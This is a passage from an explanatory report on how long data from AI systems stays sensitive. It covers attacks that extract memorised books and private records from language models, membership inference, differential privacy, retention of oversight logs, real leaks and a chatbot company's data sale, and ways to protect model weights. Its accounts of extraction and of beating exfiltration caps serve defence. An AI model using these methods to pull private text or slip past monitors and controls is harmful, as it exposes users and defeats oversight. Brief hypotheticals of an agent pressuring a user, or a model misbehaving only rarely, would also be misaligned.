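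Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, to teach GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. The fine-tuning used only novels by Haruki Murakami, and the researchers then gave the models summaries of books by other authors. On average, the models reproduced 48.5% of the words in those books. GPT-4o had reproduced about 7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories instead recovered far less, which suggests that training on real books restores access to text already in the weights.

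The 48.5% should be read with care because it counts any match of five words or more across 100 attempts per passage. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for a few books the copying was unmistakable. Runs of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

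The strongest membership tests compare the target model with reference models that the attacker trains, some with the record and some without it. The attacker measures how well each model predicts the record, then checks which group the target resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested an attack that tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters, using up to 100 million text examples. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ordinary training, in which the model sees each example once, the score stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters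 and only 0.553 for the largest. The attack worked better when examples were repeated, and training a small model twice on half the data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

Even a fairly good test can mislead when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose it correctly flags 10% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of other records. If half of the candidates are training records, 91% of its flags are right, but if only one in 100 is, 9% are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues used, is much less precise at realistic proportions when the model does not overfit its training data.

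These results suggest that membership inference is a modest threat to large language models on average, but a few unusual records, such as those of a patient with a rare disease, may be much easier to detect. A poor membership inference score also doesn't mean that extraction will fail, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

Cost also protects records today. An attacker who wanted 128 reference models, the number Hayes and colleagues settled on, would have to pay for 128 training runs like the original. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, then in 14 years, when many of today's patients will still be alive, all 128 runs will cost as much as one does now.

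### Better attacks on released models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as a raw model and a chat version trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues recovered up to 92% of a book from the raw model, by their generous measure, but only 10.5% to 24.5% from the chat version. Someone who tested only the chat version might have concluded that it retained little. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami's novels brought recovery back to between 49.7% and 80.3%, which showed that the chat training had suppressed recitation without removing the text.

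Anyone with the weights can also use methods that commercial interfaces don't normally offer, such as beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used beam search to reproduce almost the whole first Harry Potter novel from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short prompt.

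Researchers are still developing attacks on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full in 2019. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a method that examines the model's internal attention signals, which show how it relates the words in a passage to one another. A thief who takes a developer's backups may have a further advantage. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that access to several checkpoints of the same model can make extraction easier.

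A company that runs its own model can respond to a new attack. Ahmed and colleagues told the four providers about their method in September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app. It could not have withdrawn a stolen copy. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that people still have the answers they received from a service after it is withdrawn, and can apply a stronger attack to them later. Answers that companies collect for distillation could therefore also become a source of private text.

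The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data is insignificant. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), developers would have to judge this by the means people are reasonably likely to use, and those means improve over time. As Brännvall and colleagues read the draft, a model that was anonymous on publication can become personal data a few years later, when its developer can no longer recall it.

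### How closely this resembles decrypting old traffic

An adversary can keep a copy of stolen model weights, as it can with encrypted data, until a better method of extracting the contents arrives. The private text in a model can stay sensitive after the model's abilities are obsolete. An adversary that stole a model in 2026 to use it might keep the obsolete weights until 2040 to extract the medical records they retain.

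The main difference is that the right key recovers the whole message from a complete recording of encrypted traffic, while a model retains only some of its training data. No attack can extract a passage that the model never retained. This makes Mosca's inequality hard to apply, because it needs a single date on which the protection fails. Famous passages may be extracted from a model in the first year and some private ones after a decade, but most may never be extracted.

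An eavesdropper can also tell when decryption has succeeded, because the wrong key produces nonsense. But a model that can't reproduce a text often generates a convincing imitation. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, it generated scenes with the right characters and atmosphere, but none of the text met their standard for extraction. They knew this because they could compare the output with the book. Someone who recovers what looks like a stranger's diagnosis has nothing to compare it with, although an invented diagnosis can still harm the person if others believe it.

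DNA is even harder to verify, because related organisms share long stretches of it. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Evo 2, a published model that continues DNA sequences as a chatbot continues text. They repeatedly asked it to extend short pieces of DNA from bacterial viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria) and looked for continuations that agreed with one another. Of 888 groups of similar continuations, 85 matched at least 500 letters of training data. Only 22 individual continuations matched a single record and passed the other checks. After the researchers discounted sequences with near-identical relatives in the collection that supplied the prompts, 11 remained under one threshold and four under a stricter one. The study shows that such recovery is possible, but all of this DNA was public, so it doesn't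 show that anyone can extract a patient's genome.

Many extraction attacks also require the attacker to know something about the text already. Ahmed and colleagues supplied a book's opening words, and Liu and colleagues wrote their summaries from the books themselves. An adversary who has part of a person's file could try something similar to get the rest, but one who knows nothing about the person has much less information to start from.

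### Differential privacy

A developer can protect individual records before training ends by using differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one record from the finished model. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

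Here P is probability. The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise to the total. This keeps the effect of any single example too small to stand out reliably from the noise.

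Suppose an adversary believes there is a 1% chance that a particular person's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, the guarantee means that studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e, about 2.72. That gives odds of 2.72 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7%. The table shows the highest probability the adversary could justify at other settings.

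| ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

The limit set by differential privacy holds for every later attack, because an attack is only a calculation on the finished weights. The two datasets would have produced those weights with similar probabilities, and a quantum computer or a better method can't change that. In this respect differential privacy is closer to the one-time pad in the Venona story than to public-key encryption.

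As with the pad, mistakes can ruin this protection. A program may generate its noise from a short starting number called a seed, and a thief who found the seed in the training records might be able to reconstruct the noise and remove it. Programming errors can also make the protection weaker than calculated. Developers can check for them by planting test records and trying to detect them, but Brännvall and colleagues warn that a weak test may miss the fault. The guarantee covers only what comes out of training, so it doesn't protect the stored dataset.

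### What the guarantee costs

The best-known language model trained with differential privacy from the start is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a detectable amount.

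The protection came at a considerable loss of quality. The table gives scores in per cent, with GPT-2 for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and methods. But the large loss on trivia is expected, because a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like a private detail, and the method's noise suppresses both.

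Developers can instead apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy two small models lost this way. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79.5% to 46.2% at ε = 3. Relaxing the setting to ε = 8 raised its score only to 48.3%, but would let the confidence of the adversary in the earlier example rise from 1% to 97%, instead of 17%. VaultGemma lost less on the simpler task of sorting news stories by topic, falling from 90.7% to 82.5% at ε = 3. If larger models behave similarly, developers have little reason to choose weaker privacy settings. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect sensitive text that the model memorised during its main training.

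### One person in many records

The guarantee covers one record, but a person's information may appear in several. If it appears in *k* records, the limit for the person weakens from ε to *k*ε. Google's procedure could include a document in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and counted each copy separately. Seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, so under the formula an adversary's confidence could rise from 1% to near certainty. The guarantee then no longer rules out the model revealing the document, though the model may not reveal it.

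A hospital can avoid this problem if it labels every file with a patient number, because the training software can then limit the influence of each patient instead of each file. Genomes remain difficult, since relatives' files contain some of the same information. For web text, nobody has a reliable list of which pages mention which person. A model could therefore memorize a phone number that appears on 200 pages, even if training limits the influence of each page.

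Hazardous technical material needs a different remedy. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any single document, so the model can still learn a dangerous method that appears in hundreds of them. Extraction tests can also miss the danger, because a model can help someone carry out the method without reciting a passage. Leaving the material out of training is safer, though the developer must then decide whether to keep the original files.

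Regulators have not yet said how much protection is enough. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε, and the EDPB's draft doesn't mention differential privacy. A developer that publishes a medical model in 2026 must therefore choose its own value, and it can't strengthen the protection in copies that people have already downloaded.

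## What oversight logs reveal, and why they are kept

A developer can leave a document out of its training data, but it has much less control over its oversight logs, because users write much of them. People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to put in an email. The logs also contain assessments of those people by the developer's monitors and staff.

### One log entry

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to dispute a hospital bill. He attaches a letter with his genetic test result, mentions that he has been drinking heavily since he received it, and gives the agent his password for the insurer's website. The agent logs in and downloads his claims. A monitor flags the session because the agent used a password, and an employee of the developer reviews the session and decides that nothing was wrong. One log entry may hold all of this, and its parts stay sensitive for very different lengths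 of time. The periods below are rough judgements.

| Part of the entry | In this example | How long exposure can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The drinking | The man's lifetime |
| Attached file | The genetic result | His lifetime, and longer for his relatives |
| Model reasoning | The agent's plan, and its guess that he may lose his job | His lifetime for the guess, but only until better models appear for anything a rival could learn from the plan |
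| Tool calls, the agent's commands to other software | The password and the claim numbers | Until he changes the password, but longer for the claims |
| Monitor verdict | A risk score and a reason for it | Until the developer replaces the monitor, but longer if the score reflects badly on the man |
| Reviewer's note | The employee's name and reasons | Until the developer changes its review procedure |

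The entry stays sensitive for as long as any part of it does. If the man changes his password the next day, the stolen password becomes useless, but the thief still has the genetic result and the remark about drinking.

Verdicts and reviewers' notes are more useful to an adversary in bulk. With a million of them, an adversary could learn roughly what a developer looks for and how much traffic its staff review. That knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the monitor. A mistaken verdict about a person can do harm for much longer. If the monitor had wrongly scored the man as a danger to himself, an employer or insurer who saw the score ten years later might still believe it.

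### Why developers keep logs

The most obvious reason to keep oversight logs is to find out what happened when something goes wrong. If an agent deletes a customer's files, investigators need its reasoning and tool calls, in order, to tell whether the customer asked for the deletion, the agent misinterpreted a request, or someone planted an instruction in a web page the agent read.

Developers need to keep logs of uneventful sessions too, because an auditor can estimate how often a monitor misses problems only by reading entries the monitor did not flag. If 3 out of 10,000 such entries turn out to contain real problems, the monitor on a service with 100 million exchanges a day is missing about 30,000 a day. With only three cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6,000 to 88,000.

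Developers also train new monitors on old logs, since realistic examples of rare misbehaviour are hard to invent. A monitor trained this way may memorise private passages from the logs, as other models do with their training data.

### Legal duties and company policies

The European Union's AI Act will soon require some developers to keep logs. Companies must build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to record events automatically throughout their working life. The company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

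These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

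An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the six-month minimum will not cover most of the conversations that people worry about. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for keeping those incident records for at least five years. European data protection law, by contrast, forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no specific time limit.

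Company policies therefore decide how long most chat logs last. These were some of the published periods in late 2025:

| Company | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Google | Gemini conversations, by default | 18 months |
| Google | Gemini conversations that human reviewers have seen | Up to 3 years |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations of consumers who allow training on them | 5 years |
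| Anthropic | Conversations flagged for breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Safety scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic's retention periods allow a score to outlast the conversation behind it by five years. This sensibly limits what could be stolen, because a score contains much less information than a conversation. But if the score was wrong, the text that could have shown the mistake may have been deleted.

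### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override these policies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing.

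OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June 2025. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, which it described as limited user data from April to September 2025. A user who deleted a conversation in June, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, could not make OpenAI erase it.

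In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps, but the rest of a conversation can still identify someone. Few people share the man's combination of genetic condition, insurer and dispute over a particular bill.

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding datasets and logs, and one of their lawyers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the plaintiffs allege the deleted material included ChatGPT conversations, and that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its logs for their content. By early November,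 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Databases left open

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, took only minutes to find a database of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' conversations in plain text, secret keys for accessing software, and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. DeepSeek could replace the exposed keys, but it could not make the conversations private again if someone had already copied them.

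A larger case became public a year later. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app, exposed messages that included questions about suicide and making drugs. The researcher who found them counted 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, gives over 406 million records and more than 18 million users. The message and record counts may measure different things, but each is hundreds of times the size of the DeepSeek table.

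Chat & Ask AI passes its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The app's operator kept its own copy of the messages, so the leak would have happened even if those companies had protected their logs perfectly.

Someone holding a leaked collection like this has little reason to wait for better search tools. At 200 tokens each, 300 million messages come to 60 billion tokens. If a small AI model costs 10 cents per million tokens, using it to read every message and pick out the most damaging ones would cost $6,000. At the same price, reading a year of logs from the earlier hypothetical service, about 330 terabytes, would cost about $7 million. A state could already afford that, but a blackmailer might wait for the price to fall.

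### The sale of Character.AI

Logs can also pass to a new owner legally. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether it could sell their conversations. When users asked the chatbot about privacy, it told them it was a confidential space and would share nothing without permission.

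On 16 November Character.AI signed a contract to sell its app, models, brand and user data to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract called for a court order allowing the transfer of users' conversations without further consent, and that Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed.

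A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says the data for sale included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

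The attorneys general also complained that nobody knew who was behind the buyer, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Justice Department's office and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman then dropped their objections to the bidder, although identifying the backer does not restrict what the buyer may do with the conversations.

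Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the conversations are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and the data linked to them. This exclusion meets one of the states' main demands, although it presumably misses children who registered with a false age. The buyer says it is committed to high privacy standards, but the announcement includes no binding limit on resale. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions.

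Encryption offers no protection in a sale like this, because the buyer needs readable data to run the service. Character.AI was founded in 2021 and went bankrupt five years later. A 20-year-old who confided in one of its characters may want the conversation to stay private for another 60 years.

### Proving that an old log is genuine

An investigator needs to know that nobody has changed a log since the events it describes. Wiz reports that DeepSeek's open database gave visitors full control, so an intruder might have altered or deleted entries as well as read them.

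A developer can guard against alteration with a digital signature, a number it calculates from the log and a private key. Anyone can check the number with the matching public key. Most current signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves, so someone with a cryptographically relevant quantum computer could work out the private key and sign anything as the developer.

Most signatures can be replaced shortly before the signature method is broken, but a log may still be needed as evidence in court many years later. Suppose a developer signs a log in 2026, the signature method is broken in 2034, and the log becomes evidence in 2038. By then a forger could write a false log, date it 2026 and sign it with the developer's key. The developer could also claim that a genuine log was forged, and the court could not tell from the signature alone whether it was.

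Independent proof that the log existed before 2034 would help. This starts with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Shor's algorithm does not help to forge one.

In a hash chain, the program calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

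*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is the hash function. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 30 give the fingerprints 12, 29 and 33. If someone later changes the 45 to 46, the last two fingerprints become 30 and 40, and anyone who wrote down the original 33 can see that the log has changed. In the toy version, a forger could restore the 33 by also changing the last entry to 23, but nobody knows how to find such a correction for SHA-256.

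The chain can't reveal tampering if the developer holds the only copy, because anyone who alters an entry can recalculate all the later fingerprints. Someone outside the developer has to keep the latest fingerprint. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, proposed methods for this. From 1995, Surety, a company they founded, printed a fingerprint each week in the classified notices of the New York Times. A forger could not have backdated a document without changing old copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

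A trusted timestamp is more convenient. The developer sends a fingerprint of the log to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both without seeing the log. But if the service signs with RSA or an elliptic curve, a forger can eventually fake the timestamp too. The archive's owner must get a new timestamp, under a post-quantum signature, before the old method is broken.

Protecting old logs from forgery is much easier than protecting old traffic from decryption. A developer that timestamps its whole archive a month before its signature method is broken protects even ten-year-old entries. But it is hard to know when that month is, because someone might break the method earlier than expected and keep it secret. Waiting also saves almost nothing, because one 32-byte fingerprint can cover a whole day of logs.

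None of this shows that a log was accurate or complete when the developer made it. If staff leave out an embarrassing entry before calculating the fingerprints, the chain will still pass every check.

### How much to keep

Developers have reason to keep logs longer because people often discover problems late. Suppose the average delay between an incident and its discovery is 60 days, with the same chance of discovery each day. If a developer keeps logs for *r* days, the share of incidents it discovers while it still has the relevant entry is 1 − e^(−*r*/60). The last column shows how much text a thief could take at once from the hypothetical service that adds 0.9 terabytes a day.

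| Logs kept for | Incidents discovered in time | Text a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 6 terabytes |
| 30 days | 39% | 27 terabytes |
| 180 days | 95% | 162 terabytes |
| 1 year | 99.8% | 329 terabytes |
| 5 years | Nearly all | 1,643 terabytes |

On these assumptions, keeping logs for six months instead of one is well worth the extra exposure. Extending that to five years exposes ten times as much text to cover the last 5% of incidents. But the result depends heavily on the incidents that take longest to discover. If a tenth of incidents took three years to discover on average, six months of logs would cover 87% of all incidents and five years would cover 98%. The slow cases may also be the most serious, such as a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances or an intruder who avoids notice.

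People who favour early deletion can cite every case above. A thief, a court or a buyer can obtain only what still exists, and users suffer most of the harm when logs get out. Deletion also protects against methods of theft that nobody has thought of yet. But deletion cannot be undone, so a developer that deletes a log before anyone suspects a problem may never learn what its system did.

Developers can partly resolve this conflict by deleting some log data sooner than the rest. An auditor can estimate how often a monitor fails from a random sample, so the developer can delete most uneventful conversations after a few weeks without much loss. It can keep tool calls and verdicts for longer than prompts and attachments, and remove passwords immediately. If it builds the hash chain from fingerprints of the entries, it can later delete an entry and keep only its fingerprint, and the rest of the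 chain will still pass the checks. The developer needs to add random characters to a short entry such as "approved" before hashing it, or someone could recover the entry from its fingerprint by trying likely words. It must delete those characters along with the entry.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with investigations, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. An investigator might need the man's remark about his drinking, which seems irrelevant to the agent's behavior, to determine whether the agent used it to pressure him into accepting a settlement.

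Developers are also poor judges of how long to keep their logs. Old conversations are useful for training, so developers have a reason to keep too much, but they also have a reason to delete too soon, because the logs may contain evidence against them. The EU's six-month minimum retention rule addresses only early deletion, and only for high-risk systems.

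## Storage controls, and what they can do once a copy is taken

A developer can make a copy of stored data harder to take, harder to decrypt or less useful to keep. Most of these controls, such as deleting a log, do not help once a thief has a copy. Those that still help mostly depend on the copy being encrypted.

### Making copies harder to take

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies. If each site that stores a model's weights has a 2% chance of a successful break-in each year, a developer with ten sites has an 18% annual chance of having a copy stolen, while one with three sites has a 6% chance. Keeping fewer copies also slows recovery when a site fails and delays researchers who would otherwise make their own copy.

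Limiting access is more contentious. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered limiting access that much unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also suggests that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each new copy. Without joint approval, a thief with one employee's password could do anything that employee is permitted to do.

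A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, for example by using cables that can carry only a small amount. RAND gives 5% of the size of the weights per year as a possible limit. For a 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, so stealing the full file would take 20 years. But many models still work well when each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the theft to five years. If a thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, the theft would take 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their stored size.

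A busy public service could not operate under one such cap. The hypothetical service handles 0.9 terabytes of text in its 100 million daily exchanges. If a third of that text is outgoing, the service would use up the year's allowance in eight hours. The developer could divide the work among some 1,100 separately capped groups of machines, but a thief who controlled several groups could take a different part of the file from each.

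Caps also do little to protect small secrets. The most damaging conversations in a log might fit in one email, and so might the idea behind a new training method. RAND later extended its work to such ideas and found them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

The strictest control is a separate network with no outside connection. This prevents remote theft and leaves no external traffic for an attacker to harvest and decrypt later. However, staff have to work on site and carry every file in or out on a drive. An employee can still smuggle files out on a hidden storage device.

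### Making copies harder to unlock

For transfers that must use a network, the main protection is hybrid key exchange. The two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then join the two secrets and hash them to get the AES key. An adversary who solves only one exchange still lacks the other secret and can't calculate the key. The ML-KEM messages add about 2.3 kilobytes to each connection, which is negligible beside a 2-terabyte file. The protection usually fails when one machine is too old to support ML-KEM. The software may then fall back on an exchange without ML-KEM, and do so without warning, unless an administrator has disabled that option.

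Hybrid key exchange can't protect a file that an adversary has already recorded under an older method. If a developer sends its weights to a data centre in 2026 under an elliptic-curve exchange and sends the same file again in 2027 under a hybrid one, an adversary who recorded the first transfer would only need to break the elliptic-curve exchange to get the weights.

Encrypting disks with AES-256 takes little processing time because modern processors have built-in circuits for it. The weak point is the key. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so staff can use it to decrypt files but can't copy the keys out. The developer must buy at least two, since losing the only one means losing the data. An intruder who takes over an authorised account can still use the module to decrypt files.

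Weights are hardest to protect while a model is running, because the processor needs them unencrypted. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, which releases the key only to software with an approved signature. Even the machine's administrator can't read them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though in 2024 it was not ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, still relied on the host computer's main processor for some of the protection, and manufacturers did not claim to withstand physical attacks.

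Approved software can leak weights too. Anyone who can run a harmless-looking program a trillion times can copy a trillion-parameter model by reading the weight at a different position each time. Developers have to check what permitted operations can do in combination, which is much harder than checking them one at a time.

### An AES-256 backup with an RSA-wrapped key

Suppose a developer backs up 2 terabytes of weights in March 2026. The backup program picks a random AES-256 key and encrypts the weights with it. It then encrypts that key with the developer's 2,048-bit RSA public key, a step called key wrapping, and writes the 256-byte result at the start of the drive. The RSA private key stays in a hardware security module. This arrangement is popular because an intruder on the backup machine can't use it to decrypt old backups.

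In an example with small numbers, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the AES key is the number 4. The program computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and writes the remainder, 31, on the drive. The private key is 7. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the AES key. A thief who has 33, 3 and 31 can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20, and the private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, and the thief can use it to recover the AES key from 31.

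Now suppose a spy copies the drive in April 2026 and the developer finds out a year later. It has three obvious responses:

- It can wrap the AES key again with ML-KEM. This is quick, because only the first few kilobytes of each drive change, and it protects every backup that nobody has copied, provided the program overwrites the old wrapped key. The spy's drive still has the original 256 bytes.
- It can encrypt the weights again under a new AES key. This takes hours per drive and also leaves the spy's copy as it was.
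- It can destroy the RSA private key. The developer can then no longer open its own backup, but an adversary with a suitable quantum computer can calculate the private key from the public one.

None of these helps with the stolen copy. The adversary would not need to attack AES, because breaking the RSA key, which Gidney estimates would take up to a week, would be enough to decrypt the copy. If the developer had used the same RSA key for monthly backups over five years, breaking it would expose all 60.

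The third response would have worked if the program had wrapped the AES key with a second AES key that never left the module. Once the developer destroyed the second key, the spy would have to break AES-256. The developer would still need to check how the first key reached the module. If that key was sent over a network connection secured by an elliptic-curve key exchange, an adversary who recorded the connection could one day recover the key and decrypt the stolen drive.

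### Deletion and cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unusable by destroying its key. It is useful because a large service that deletes a file can't be sure of finding every copy among its backups. If the developer encrypts each day's logs under a separate key and destroys that key after 180 days, every encrypted copy of that day's logs becomes unreadable at once, wherever it is.

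To erase one conversation but keep the rest of the day's logs, the developer must encrypt each conversation with its own key. At 32 bytes per key, 100 million conversations a day need 3.2 gigabytes of keys. The keys take up much less space than the text, but the developer must protect them and be able to destroy any of them reliably. If the developer backs up the key store like any other database, deleted keys will survive in the backups. NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media accept cryptographic erasure, but they warn against relying on it if copies of the key may exist elsewhere or if someone stored the data unencrypted first. Destroying a key also doesn't erase readable extracts, such as a training set that staff made from the logs.

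Forward secrecy, a kind of automatic cryptographic erasure, fails against harvest now, decrypt later because the adversary can recalculate the discarded secrets. For the same reason, destroying a key protects a stolen copy only if the adversary has no other way to get the key.

The table shows what each control does in three situations.

| Control | No copy taken yet | Encrypted copy taken | Readable copy taken |
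|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, limited access | Fewer chances to steal | No effect on that copy | No effect on that copy |
| Cap on outgoing data | Slows the theft of large files | No effect | May have stopped the thief partway |
| Separate network | Prevents tapping and remote theft | No effect | No effect |
| Hybrid key exchange | Protects future transfers | No effect on recordings of older transfers | No effect |
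| AES-256 with the key in separate hardware | A stolen drive yields only an encrypted copy | Holds unless the thief gets or calculates the key | No effect |
| Confidential computing | Hides weights from whoever runs the machine | Helps keep the key from leaking later | No effect |
| Destroying the key | Erases all encrypted copies, including the owner's | Works if there is no other way to get the key | No effect |
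| Deleting the data | Leaves less to steal | No effect | No effect |

The owner cannot recall a readable copy once someone has taken it. A court can order a known company to delete its copy, but not a foreign intelligence service. The owner can sometimes make the contents less useful by changing passwords exposed in a stolen log or fixing software flaws that a stolen model could exploit. Differential privacy limits what a thief can learn about individual training records from stolen weights, but only if the developer applied it during training.

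### RAND's five security levels

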